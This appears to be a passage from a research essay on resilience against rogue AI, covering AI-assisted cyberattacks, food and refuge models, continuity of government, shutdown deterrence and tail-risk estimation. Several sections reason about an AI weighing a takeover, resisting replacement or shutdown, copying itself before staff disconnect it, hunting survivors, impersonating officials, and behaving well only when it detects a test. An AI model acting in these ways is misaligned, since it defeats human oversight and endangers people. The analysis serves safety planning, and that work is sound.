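Cyberattacks are a closer comparison to rogue AI, because attackers can respond to defences. On 3 November 2026, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Richard Horne, warned that Britain might soon face an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a similar increase in attackers exploiting them. Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*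 (2026) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks and dated its start to September. So even a specialist agency took time to recognise a change already under way.

The attackers use software that security professionals designed to test their own defences. They combine it with cheap open models, or with other models they access through illegal resellers, to rapidly probe everything a target has connected to the internet. Some victims suffered outages, and others lost control of their systems. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave the AI only rudimentary instructions. Within 90 minutes, the AI had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's software handled database commands.

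The NCSC's main finding is that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. None of the weaknesses was new, and the attacks create so much unusual activity that defenders can easily notice them. This is evidence that ordinary precautions still work against current AI-assisted attackers.

But the finding covers only the attacks that the NCSC saw, and quiet ones are the most likely to be missing. The agency also warned that future tools may be stealthier, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). And many organisations don't follow good practice. If good practice stops 95% of attacks but only 15% of organisations follow it, as with the Australian government bodies, successful attacks fall by only about 14%.

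The attackers' tools are also improving. On 1 December, a week after its reassuring finding, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, although nobody had planted a flaw in it. The NCSC advised organisations to connect less to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. It also expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to its *Cyber chief* (2026).

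Fixing flaws that quickly is also risky. CrowdStrike's faulty update was a security measure that the company sent to customers everywhere at once. Trying an update on a few machines first would catch many such mistakes, but it leaves the other machines exposed for longer. Johnson reports that US policymakers are already concerned about outages that appear to result partly from the rush to fix flaws that AI has found.

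Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears away the undergrowth that makes such fires dangerous. Organisations that replace their old, insecure systems may end up stronger. This optimistic view assumes that the damage stays small enough for people to recover.

### An attacker that keeps attacking

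After an accidental fault, people can usually repair each system once and move on. An attacker can disable it again, so what matters is how the speed of the attacks compares with the speed of repairs. Suppose a fraction *a* of the working systems fails each day and people repair a fraction *r* of the broken ones. In the long run, the share out of action is:

share out of action = a / (a + r)

Some illustrative figures show how much this changes the outcome:

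| Situation | Working systems that fail each day | Broken systems repaired each day | Share out of action in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fault that has ended | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| A persistent attacker | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| The same attacker, with repair teams overwhelmed | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| An attacker that learns from each repair | 30% | 10% | 75% |

In the CrowdStrike outage (first row), every repaired computer stayed repaired once the company had withdrawn the update. A rapid recovery like this is evidence about *r* but not about *a*.

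The blackout in Spain and Portugal may not even be a good guide to *r*. A simultaneous attack on many countries would leave fewer neighbours with power or technicians to spare. The attacker could also target the recovery itself, for example by corrupting backup files weeks in advance or disabling the few hydroelectric plants that can restart a grid that has shut down. During the blackout, those plants still worked, and grid operators could coordinate with one another and with functioning governments.

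The criminals behind the autumn attacks adapt, but they probably want money or information, so they have reasons to leave their victims able to pay. A rogue AI trying to stop people from shutting it down might have no such reason. Real disruptions still reveal weaknesses. If an airline needs days to recover from an accidental fault with a known fix, it is unlikely to recover faster from an attack by a capable opponent.

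### Krueger's objection

Supporters of resilience mainly argue that it helps whatever the threat turns out to be. Simons and colleagues add that people can build resilience without listing every possible failure in advance. This gives it an advantage over a shutdown mechanism, which needs a trigger, and over hardening, which has to cover the routes an attacker will actually use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also presents work on current AI cyberthreats as preparation for the next generation.

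David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, disagrees about the priorities. A January 2026 survey asked what would make people and societies resilient in the age of AI. Krueger (2026) answered that the questions seemed to assume humans would continue to exist, and that all other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". Krueger expects AI to surpass human intelligence in all areas in about five years unless the world changes course, and thinks human extinction or complete disempowerment could be more likely than not. Krueger mainly wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

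Krueger is right that a stronger power grid has no lasting value if everyone dies, but that removes its value only in worlds that end in extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 60% should still count 40% of the benefit resilience would have if survival were certain. Jackson, who was not replying to Krueger, complains that strategic thinking has focused too much on the extremes of extinction and abundance. Jackson's own scenarios all lie between the two, so they support resilience in those worlds but don't address Krueger's point about the worst ones.

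A better reply is that resilience might make extinction less likely, if Gruetzemacher is right that it would make leaders more willing to order a drastic shutdown. Suppose there is a 60% chance of an incident that will cause extinction unless a shutdown stops it, and shutdowns work half the time. If resilience makes leaders 10 percentage points more likely to order one, it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much resilience affects leaders' willingness, but an effect much smaller than 10 points could still matter a lot.

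This reply applies only to incidents that a shutdown could stop. Krueger also worries about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose their influence to AI. There might be no outage to recover from and no obvious moment to shut anything down. A ban could prevent this where a stronger grid could not. The case for Krueger's priorities therefore depends largely on whether a ban is achievable and how much resilience work would divert money and attention from pursuing one.

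Others fear that resilience will become an excuse for haste. Simons and colleagues acknowledge that technology companies have used the word in promotional material and in arguments against regulation. Such uses can make risky AI seem inevitable and leave everyone else to adjust to it. They propose using the word precisely and measuring what the companies themselves contribute. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI, just as countries build flood defences while also cutting emissions.

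These replies show that people can support both, but not that they will. Frelinger and Mueller, for example, explicitly don't want to restrict the pace of AI. If resilience reduces the damage from each incident by 30%, the benefit disappears once greater confidence leads to about 43% more incidents. Jackson's argument could have the opposite effect, because a country that believes it can come second and still benefit most has less reason to rush.

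## Models of survival without infrastructure or government

Spain and Portugal had their electricity back in less than a day. If a rogue AI wrecked power grids around the world, or governments kept them off to contain it, the outage could last for months or years. No modern society has lived through that, so the evidence comes mostly from models, and most of the models concern food.

### Farming without electricity, fuel or fertiliser

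Some of the best-known research on feeding people after a catastrophe deals with the loss of agriculture rather than infrastructure. In *Feeding Everyone*, Denkenberger and Pearce (2015) asked how humanity could eat for five years if crops failed or something blocked the sun. Their answer included mushrooms, bacteria that live on natural gas, food extracted from leaves, and animals raised on partly rotted wood. They assumed that most infrastructure would survive and that countries would keep trading and cooperating. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers how the United States could feed itself with no agriculture or foreign trade, but also assumes undamaged infrastructure. In a long global blackout, crops would still grow, but farmers would lack the fertiliser, pesticides, fuel and pumped water that make modern harvests so large.

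*Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues) uses historical yields to estimate how far harvests would fall without industry. Japanese rice yields in 1870 were about 40% below the world average in 2000, and American wheat yields in 1860 were about 70% below it. The paper therefore assumes a 60% drop from current yields. People could make up for much of this loss by eating the grain that now goes to livestock and biofuels, halving waste, and planting more beans and peas, which add nitrogen to the soil. The harvest would then cover 115% of what humanity needs.

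That margin is thin. It disappears if yields fall by 65% instead of 60%. The food would also grow in the wrong places:

| Continent | Food per person (kcal a day) | Months of stored food | People who would have to move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North America | 5,500 | 9.7 | 400 million arrive |
| South America | 3,300 | 5.0 | None |
| Europe | 1,300 | 6.9 | 280 million leave |
| Asia | 2,200 | 3.4 | None |
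| Oceania | 7,400 | 13.2 | 40 million arrive |
| Africa | 1,800 | 1.7 | 160 million leave |

These figures imply a requirement of about 2,100 kcal a day, which Asia barely meets. If its harvest were 10% smaller than estimated, about 250 million more people would have to move. The migrants would cross the oceans in wind-powered ships, which would return with grain. At an average of five knots, a typical voyage of 12,000 km would take nearly two months, about as long as Africa's stores would last without a harvest. Cole and colleagues think fishing, food from crop residues and newly cleared land would probably make migration between continents unnecessary. They leave economics and politics for future work.

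Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, replaced the historical comparison with a statistical model. They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across at the equator and estimated how the yields of four crops vary with nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. They then calculated what the same cells would produce without the inputs that depend on industry. The model adds effects on the logarithm of the yield, so effects on the yield itself multiply. For wheat, going from the most nitrogen to the least cuts the yield by 45%, and the same change in pesticides cuts it by 39%. A field with both reductions would keep 0.55 × 0.61, or about 34%, of its yield.

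In the first year, farmers would still have enough diesel for their machines and roughly a tenth of the usual fertiliser. Yields would fall by between 15% (soya beans) and 37% (wheat). From the second year, with those stocks gone, the losses would reach 35% for rice, 42% for soya beans and 48% for wheat and maize. Parts of Central Europe could lose 75% of their yields, while most African countries would lose much less because their farms use fewer industrial inputs.

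These losses are smaller than the 60% that Cole and colleagues assumed, but Moersdorf and colleagues expect the real losses to be larger than their estimates. For instance, they had no usable data on seeds. Most maize grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy every year, and seed saved from those plants may do badly.

I also worry about the model's comparison between farms that use many inputs and farms elsewhere that use few. A farm that has never had a tractor has people and animals to do the work, but a farm in Iowa that suddenly lost its tractors would have neither. The model also estimates that rice would yield over 10% more without pesticides, which suggests a problem with its estimates. Researchers could check some of this cheaply by paying farmers to work a few fields without fuel or fertiliser for several seasons.

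### Trade and cooperation

Many countries depend on imported food. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, put the second-phase yields from Moersdorf and colleagues into a model of trade in wheat, maize, rice and soya beans. In the model, a 30% fall in a country's yield cuts all its exports by 30%, and countries don't find new trading partners. Most countries would lose 25–50% of their food imports.

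The proportional rule probably understates importers' losses. Suppose a country grows 100 million tonnes of wheat, eats 70 million and exports 30 million. If its yield falls by 40%, the model still has it exporting 18 million tonnes, which leaves 42 million for its own people. A real government would probably ban exports, and importers would lose all the wheat they bought from that country. Jehn and colleagues expect such bans and describe their results as the minimum change. They also leave out the loss of transport, which could make an infrastructure collapse worse for trade than a nuclear winter with similar average yields.

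Other needs look easier to meet than food. *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) found that nearly everyone could have water, shelter, basic health care and transport in the short and medium term. *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured* concludes that, with minimal preparation, everyone could eat even if the sun were blocked and industry failed at the same time.

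These results are not independent. David Denkenberger co-authored most of the studies and the field's recent review, *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025). The trade model takes its yields directly from the farming model, so errors in those yields carry over.

Calorie models can show that a long blackout need not starve everyone, which is useful because many people assume it would. They cannot show that people would share the food. In the 1990s Cuba and North Korea both lost subsidised Soviet fuel and fertiliser. Cubans went hungry, but North Korea had a famine that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Floods and the government both made the North Korean famine worse, and a model of yields alone would not capture most of the difference between the two countries.

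This research covers the loss of infrastructure much better than the loss of government. Someone has to ration the grain, decide which animals to slaughter, guard the seed for next year and persuade Canadians to take in millions of Europeans. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* uses the term "global catastrophic food failure" for shortages that overwhelm both governments and companies. In that situation, the technical solutions might still exist with nobody able to organise them.

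### Refuges and preserved knowledge

A refuge is a bet with a smaller goal, keeping some people alive even if most die. It could be a sealed shelter for a few hundred people or an island nation of millions.

A small shelter can store enough food to last through several bad years, so food is not its main constraint. A rule of thumb in conservation biology is that a population needs about 50 breeding members to avoid serious inbreeding in the short run and about 500 to keep its genetic variety in the long run. One person needs about 225 kg of grain a year for 2,100 kcal a day, so five years' supply for 500 people is about 560 tonnes, or 22 large lorry loads. They would also need vitamins, clean water and medicine. The same grain supply for eight billion people would be 9 billion tonnes, more than three times the world's annual grain harvest, so humanity as a whole would have to go on producing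 food.

A shelter's location matters less than whether anyone is inside when the catastrophe begins. People can travel to an empty refuge if they are warned, but a refuge for a catastrophe that comes without warning must always be occupied. Its residents would have to live apart from everyone else, possibly for years. Rotating crews would make this more bearable, though each change of crew would break the isolation.

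Island nations already have permanent residents, farms, doctors and engineers. A good candidate would grow more food than it eats, have its own energy and water, be far from likely targets, and have a government that people obey. Australia and New Zealand do well on food, since Oceania has the largest surplus per person and the largest stores in the table above. But in Moersdorf and colleagues' model, Oceania and North America suffer the worst losses of any continent, at almost 48% once stocks run out, because their farms depend so heavily on industrial inputs.

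Recovery needs much more than survival. Five hundred people can't run a factory that makes antibiotics or computer chips. Large power transformers take 12 to 24 months to produce even when industry is working, and after a global collapse the factories that make them would have no power. Survivors would probably have to return to simpler technology and work up from there.

Preserved knowledge could shorten this process. Cole and colleagues point out that instructions for living without industry have to reach people beforehand, since nobody could send them afterwards. Printed manuals are cheap, but reading about ploughing with oxen is very different from doing it. Moersdorf and colleagues note that some small farms still use traditional methods and could teach others. They consider the first year especially valuable because tractors would still run while people built wagons, made tools and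 learned. Cole and colleagues also suggest storage for species that starving people might otherwise wipe out, similar to the seed vault on Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic, which uses natural cold to help preserve seeds.

### Continuity of government

Governments have long prepared for the loss of their leaders. Continuity plans name successors, keep some of them away from the capital and provide protected places to work. The United States built several bunkers during the Cold War, including Raven Rock in Pennsylvania for the military and one under the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia for Congress.

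These plans increase the chance that someone has lawful authority after a disaster. If five possible successors are in different places and each has an independent 50% chance of being alive and reachable, the chance that at least one is available is 97%. But if the communications they all depend on have a 30% chance of failing, that chance drops to 68%. The survivors also need to prove who they are. An AI that could imitate a president's voice might issue its own orders, or convince two successors that each was in charge.

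The journalist Garrett Graff is sceptical of such planning in his history *Raven Rock* (2017), whose subtitle describes a secret plan for the government to save itself "While the Rest of Us Die". Past experience gives some grounds for doubt. The Greenbrier bunker stayed secret for three decades until a newspaper exposed it in 1992, which ended its usefulness. On 11 September 2001, the president had trouble reaching officials from Air Force One, even though the telephone network and the power grid were still working in nearly all of the country.

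Gruetzemacher cites Graff as a reason to doubt that official resilience plans would work on a national scale, since resilience plans and continuity plans both have to prepare for an enormous disruption under political constraints. Secrecy makes this analogy hard to test. Even a perfect continuity plan would save only the top of a government, which cannot distribute grain without local officials, lorries and fuel. People who have lost all contact with the capital may depend more on a mayor who has the keys to the grain store and the authority to open it than on surviving national leaders.

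### Living through a deliberate shutdown

Most of these preparations are for surviving a disaster, but Gruetzemacher also wants people to be able to survive the emergency response to one, such as a government cutting power or networks to contain an AI. Unlike a destructive attack, a deliberate shutdown leaves the equipment intact, so people can turn it back on. But the shutdown has to last until the AI is no longer a threat, and the harm grows with time. Gruetzemacher notes that losing the gas supply could be especially dangerous in cold places in winter. According to the paper, no state has yet acted on the research into feeding people after a catastrophe.

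The first step of the argument is that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if it would do less harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a rogue AI will kill everyone unless a shutdown stops it, and that a long shutdown works half the time but kills 20% of the population. Ordering one saves more lives than it takes, on average, only if leaders are at least 33% sure that the threat is real. If stored food and backup systems cut the deaths to 5%, the threshold falls to about 10%.

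This large effect follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on a theory of how leaders think. However, officials in the simulated crises hesitated mostly because they did not know who was attacking or which machines to switch off, and stored food solves neither problem. A lower threshold also means more false alarms. If leaders acted every time they were 10% sure, nine out of ten shutdowns would be mistakes, and in this example each mistake would kill 5% of the population. Better preparation therefore makes good verification more valuable.

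The second step is deterrence, which depends on whether an AI considering a takeover expects people to shut down the systems it needs. If a shutdown would starve millions, the threat is not very credible. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 100 points, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 60. It will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. If there is a 40% chance that leaders would order a shutdown, and a shutdown would work half the time, the AI has an 80% chance of success and makes the attempt. If preparation raises the chance of an order to 90%, the AI's chance of success drops to 55% and it cooperates.

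The result depends mostly on the 60 points. For an AI that faces replacement, cooperation might be worth only 10, so even a 55% chance of success would be worth taking. Deterrence also requires the AI to know about the preparations and believe in them. Publishing the details would help, but the AI would also learn which warehouses and backup systems to attack first. And an AI that takes the threat seriously might respond by moving more slowly, so that nobody had a clear reason to order a shutdown. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that deterrence can't help with accidental loss of control.

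Nobody has tested this on AI systems, but a partial test is possible. Researchers could put current models in simulated settings where they would gain by resisting their operators, vary the likelihood and effectiveness of a shutdown, and measure how often the models resist. If they resisted much less when shutdown was more likely or more effective, that would show that some models can be deterred, though a model that recognised the test might behave differently outside it.

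### An AI that looks for survivors

Refuges make the most sense against temporary dangers, such as a blackout, soot in the atmosphere or an epidemic, but an AI could keep searching for survivors.

Suppose there are 20 refuges and a disaster destroys each with an independent probability of 50%. The chance that at least one survives is over 99.999%. Suppose instead that an AI searches for all 20 and has a 10% chance each year of finding any given refuge. The chance that at least one is still hidden is about 10% after 50 years and about 0.05% after a century. The real odds could be worse, because a single list of building permits or suppliers might reveal all the refuges at once. Better hiding would delay discovery, but the survivors would have to stay hidden indefinitely, so they could hardly rebuild anything.

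Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, emphasise that an AI need not be hostile to cause a catastrophe, and that extinction is harder to bring about than collapse. People live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would reach all the survivors as well as what would destroy civilisation. This is a good reason not to treat every disaster as the end of humanity, but it does not show that no such explanation exists. An AI could reach survivors by deliberately searching for them, or by changing the climate or taking over farmland for its own purposes, regardless of whether anyone lives there.

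Their analysis separates three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which people can never recover, and disempowerment. They write the risk that comes through a catastrophe as:

risk = p × (1 − Q)

p is the probability of the catastrophe, and Q is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes if it happens. If p is 10% and Q is 80%, the risk is 2%, and raising Q to 90% halves it. The total risk also includes permanent outcomes that involve no such catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment, which refuges do not reduce.

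Q cannot be higher than the chance of avoiding the most likely of the three outcomes. Suppose that after some catastrophe there is a 95% chance of avoiding extinction, a 90% chance of avoiding permanent collapse and a 60% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. Q is then at most 60%. A refuge programme that raised the chance of avoiding extinction from 95% to 99% would not change that limit. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates of their own, so their analysis can show what a refuge would have to achieve but not how likely it is to succeed.

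How much survival helps therefore depends on what has happened to the AI:

| Situation | Does the danger end? | Value of food plans and refuges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An accident among AI systems brings down the grid | Usually, once people separate the systems | High |
| A government collapses, and no AI opposes recovery | Yes, though recovery may be slow | High |
| People shut down a rogue AI and remove every copy | Yes | High, and they may make the shutdown possible |
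| People stop a rogue AI but miss some copies | Perhaps not | Moderate, if people can manage without networks for years |
| An AI takes control and ignores people | No | Low, and only while it leaves them land and a livable climate |
| An AI takes control and hunts people | No | Close to zero |
| People gradually lose influence without any disaster | There is no outage to survive | None |

The case in which some copies of the AI were missed is the hardest to plan for, because recovery could restart the danger. Survivors would want to switch on the old computers for the medical textbooks and engineering drawings stored on them, but those computers might also hold the AI. Survivors would need paper copies of the most important knowledge and a clear record of which machines to leave off and why. They might have to keep those machines off for decades, even after most of the people who remembered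 the reason had died.

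## How to judge a bet that cannot be tried in advance

Nuclear weapons designers and disaster planners have worked for decades on things they cannot fully test. The designers have developed a respectable way to do this, and some of the planners' failures are instructive.

### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States carried out its 1,030th and last nuclear test in September 1992, and its warheads have been ageing since. Each year, the directors of the three national weapons laboratories must still assess whether every type of warhead would work. *Developing the Annual Assessment* (Wallace, 2018), written by the then director of Los Alamos, describes this process.

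Engineers test almost everything except the nuclear explosion. They fly test weapons with instruments in place of the nuclear package, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2022). In Nevada, they run "subcritical" experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. They simulate the rest on computers, partly using data from past nuclear explosions. They test the lorries that carry the weapons in much the same way. Lee (2026) reports in *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* that Sandia used rockets to ram a prototype into a barrier and will use the data to simulate many other crashes.

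The laboratories combine the results using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. A warhead has to pass a series of "gates", such as one stage releasing enough energy to set off the next. If a stage has to release at least 100 units of energy and the simulations predict 130, give or take 15, the margin is 30, or twice the uncertainty. The National Research Council reviewed the method for Congress and called it sound, but found that the laboratories had not identified every gate and that the method relies on expert judgement.

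The same calculation works for an AI shutdown. The one-terabyte AI from the earlier example needs about 133 minutes to copy itself over a one-gigabit connection. If drills show that staff can disconnect the building in 60 minutes, give or take 30, the margin is 73 minutes, more than twice the uncertainty. But an AI, unlike a warhead, can look for a faster connection. If it finds a ten-gigabit one, it needs only 13 minutes and the margin is negative.

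Reviewers also try to prove the directors wrong. The U.S. Code chapter *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters* requires each director to use a "red team" that includes experts from both of the other laboratories. Each director must also report every year whether any problem requires an underground test and, if so, why nothing else would solve it. Wallace says that nobody can alter the letter once Los Alamos has issued it.

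This policy has come under pressure since 2025. On 30 October that year, President Trump announced that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Defense Daily reported that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, then said the tests would involve "all the other parts" of a weapon, not nuclear explosions. Other officials have since suggested that the country might match small explosive tests that they accuse Russia and China of conducting. Schneider (2026) defends the order in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, citing years of official reports of such tests.

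The dispute is about parity with rivals. The Hoover Institution notes that no US official has given a technical reason to resume explosive testing. Jill Hruby, a former head of NNSA, thinks very small tests would provide some information but are not needed to maintain the weapons, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). The yearly assessment went ahead in November 2025, as Sandia Lab News reported, and an experiment that NNSA (2026) announced in September used only chemical explosives. No American nuclear explosion has been reported since the president's order. So certification still works as it did before 2025, although the moratorium is less secure. The statutory ban does little to protect the moratorium, because the ban lapses once a foreign state tests a weapon, and India and Pakistan both did so in 1998.

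Tail bets have no equivalent of the 1,030 nuclear test explosions. The National Research Council thought that designers could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if its design was sufficiently "close" to tested ones, and it urged the laboratories to find ways to measure closeness. A shutdown plan for a superintelligence is not close to anything people have tried. There is one encouraging exception. According to the National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program*, nobody had tested the design of the Hiroshima bomb before its use. The bomb worked, but its design was simple and its designers understood the physics well, which is a reason to prefer simple tail bets, such as a hand-operated switch, to complicated ones.

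### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied organisations that had to plan for disasters without any relevant experience. Clarke calls their plans "fantasy documents". They make a promise nobody knows how to keep look like an ordinary plan, and they mainly serve to convince people that experts are in control.

One of the book's subjects is the clean-up of huge oil spills, which Clarke had studied in Alaska a decade earlier. On 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. Alyeska, which was owned by seven oil companies, was responsible for the immediate response. Its plan was 248 pages long, and perhaps two-thirds of it was maps and equipment lists. In *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (1989), Clarke compares the plan with what happened.

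State regulators had insisted that Alyeska include a scenario for a large spill, of 8.4 million gallons. Alyeska gave it two pages and called such a spill highly unlikely. The scenario assumed that the wind would blow at five knots, every message would get through and every agency would know its job. Under the scenario, booms (floating barriers) and skimmers would arrive within five hours, crews would recover half of the oil at sea, and only 5% would stay in the environment.

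The barge that should have carried the booms was awaiting replacement, and its booms were on shore. Reloading it delayed its arrival by ten hours. Alyeska's full emergency crew took at least 14 hours to arrive. Responders had 4,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, but needed nearly 500,000. The sea was calm for the first two days, as the plan assumed, but on the third day winds of 70 miles an hour stopped the work.

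Some people blamed poor execution and thought a faster response could have contained the oil. Clarke doubts that any quantity of boom would have been enough, and considers the plan itself unsuitable for a large spill. People outside the oil industry had believed in the plan too. State regulators had approved it, and a Coast Guard admiral's first reaction to the news was that such an accident was impossible. Clarke suspects that 12 years without a disaster had made everyone complacent. But even if the chance of a disaster had been 22% a year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of going 12 years without one.

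In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) describes how planners make an unknown danger look manageable by treating it like a familiar one. Electricity companies, for instance, based their plans for nuclear accidents on plans that had worked for storms. The idea of AI circuit-breakers likewise comes from stock exchanges and reactors, and the comparison is reasonable only where AI systems actually resemble them.

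MIRI suspects AI companies of offering the same kind of reassurance. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, it complains that they present themselves as managing risk responsibly without showing their work, and invites them to publish numbers that others can criticise. Tail bets, including those MIRI favours, deserve the same scrutiny.

### Six tests

Clarke thinks some planning is useful, and Guillén notes that Clarke's book includes disasters that realistic planning made less severe. Six tests can help tell a realistic plan from a fantasy.

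Even when a bet cannot be tried in advance, its parts can be tested separately and then together. An inspector could have confirmed that Alyeska owned a barge and 7,000 feet of boom, but an unannounced drill would have revealed that the boom was not on the barge. An AI company could similarly shut down one model on a random night, without telling the staff, and time every step from the first alarm to the last disconnected machine.

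*One way to judge a plan is to list what it needs and cross out whatever the scenario would remove.* In the early 1980s, members of Congress examined the US Postal Service's plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war. The plan covered the chain of command, replacements for dead managers and the available transport. The members asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills. A plan to shut down the internet has a similar flaw if officials intend to coordinate it by telephone, because many calls now travel over the internet.

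*Paid opponents can attack the plan.* The weapons laboratories choose critics who understand the work but report to a different director. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes a similar check for AI companies, in which the developer writes a structured argument that a system is safe enough and an independent third party reviews it before a major decision. To test a shutdown plan, a red team could try to keep a harmless program running throughout the drill and earn a bonus if it succeeds.

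*Supporters should state beforehand what finding would end the project.* Supporters of agent foundations, for example, could agree that the field has failed as a way to check AI-written research if people trained in it catch no more planted errors than other mathematicians do. Suppose the theory has a 25% chance of being useful for this, and that a useful theory would pass the test 80% of the time and a useless one 20% of the time. A failure would lower the chance that the theory is useful to about 8%, and a pass would raise it to about 57%. Without an agreement, supporters could explain away a failure by saying that the errors were the wrong kind.

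*Part of a bet's value is the benefit it brings if the scenario never comes.* A water company that can run its pumps by hand is better off in any computer outage. But planners should count only benefits that would not have happened anyway. If the company was about to install manual controls after its last outage, an AI safety donor who pays for them achieves very little.

*The harm a bet could do by misfiring or reassuring people too much should count against it.* Alyeska once had a team that only prepared for and responded to spills, but by the early 1980s the company was confident enough to give the team's members other main duties. Guillén finds the book unclear on whether fantasy documents are harmful or just useless, but suspects they are harmful because people who trust a plan may be less careful. As with resilience, the extra confidence could cancel the benefit.

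### Behaviour too rare to observe

Testing the parts is especially difficult when one of them is an AI model that almost never misbehaves. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After a million such tests, the rate could still be about three in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion requests, and a single failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

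The Alignment Research Center, Christiano's theory group, tried to estimate such risks without having to find a failure. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* imagines an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest something like a doomsday device. For a model M, a detector C that recognises catastrophic suggestions and a range of requests D, the researchers want to know:

P(C flags M's answer to a request drawn from D)

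Even billions of samples might contain no catastrophic answer, so the researchers look at how the network produces its answers. Suppose the detector flags an answer only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active in 1% of cases. If the features are independent, the chance of a flag is 0.01^20, or 10^−40. In practice, the researchers describe the activity in one layer of the network with a statistical distribution, calculate the approximate distribution in the next layer, and continue until they reach the detector's output.

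Estimating the chance that a model will act catastrophically could provide a warning even if the model is deceptive. A model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test will presumably mistake a test for real use now and then, perhaps once in a trillion times, and misbehave. No red team would find such a rare failure, but a good estimate could show that it was far more likely than in an honest model, which would hardly ever produce an elaborate catastrophe by accident.

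So far this is mostly a hope. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that its methods had not beaten importance sampling, an established technique that tests more of the riskiest inputs and then corrects for the oversampling. It also did not know how to build a suitable detector. The independence assumption can also be wrong by a huge factor. If one hidden cause activates all 20 features together in 1% of cases, the chance of a flag is 1 in 100, not the 1 in 10^40 that independence implies.

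In 2025, researchers at Anthropic took a different approach, based on the statistics that engineers use to predict extreme floods. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear. They do this for many requests and track how the highest chance grows as they add more. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 requests has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing the harmful answer, the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in a million chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the trend continues, the riskiest of 10 million requests has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The researchers found that such forecasts could work for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

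An extrapolation like this is useful to a company about to release a model to millions of people, but it assumes that later requests will resemble earlier ones. The trend may break if the model recognises that it is no longer being tested, if users deliberately look for dangerous requests, or if the next model has new abilities. Researchers must also decide which harmful answer to look for. The method therefore works best when progress is gradual and the danger is familiar, and worst in the scenarios that tail bets are for.

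### The bets compared

The table applies the tests to the main bets. The columns on warning, continuity and a functioning state show what a bet needs once the scenario begins. "Partly" means the bet would work less well without that condition. The entries are judgements based on the evidence for each bet.

| Bet | Needs warning? | Needs continuity? | Needs a functioning state? | What people can test now | Value in ordinary worlds | Possible harm |
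| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent foundations, finished by people | No | No | Only if it relies on a pause | Whether it predicts how real networks behave | Low so far | False confidence in theorems that do not apply |
| Agent foundations, finished by AI | Partly | Yes | No | Whether it helps people to find planted errors | Moderate | Mistakes that nobody notices |
| Hardened infrastructure | No | No, if the limits hold | Mostly no | Attacks on single sites, computer-checked proofs | High | Machines stop when authorisation fails |
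| Scheduled restarts from clean copies | No | Partly | No | Almost everything, on one system | Moderate | Predictable downtime |
| Automatic circuit-breakers | Yes | Partly | No | Speed and false-alarm rate | Moderate | False alarms, sabotage |
| Government shutdown orders | Yes | Partly | Yes | Drills at single sites, exercises | Low | Abuse of power |
| Global measures of last resort | Yes | Partly | Yes | Very little | None | War, collapse of services |
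| Backup systems and firebreaks | No | Partly | Partly | Recovery in drills and real outages | High | Complacency |
| Food plans | No | No | Partly, at least local government | Farming without fuel or fertiliser | High in other disasters | Leaders order shutdowns too readily |
| Refuges | Only if they stand empty | No | No | Long trial stays | Low | Little beyond the cost |

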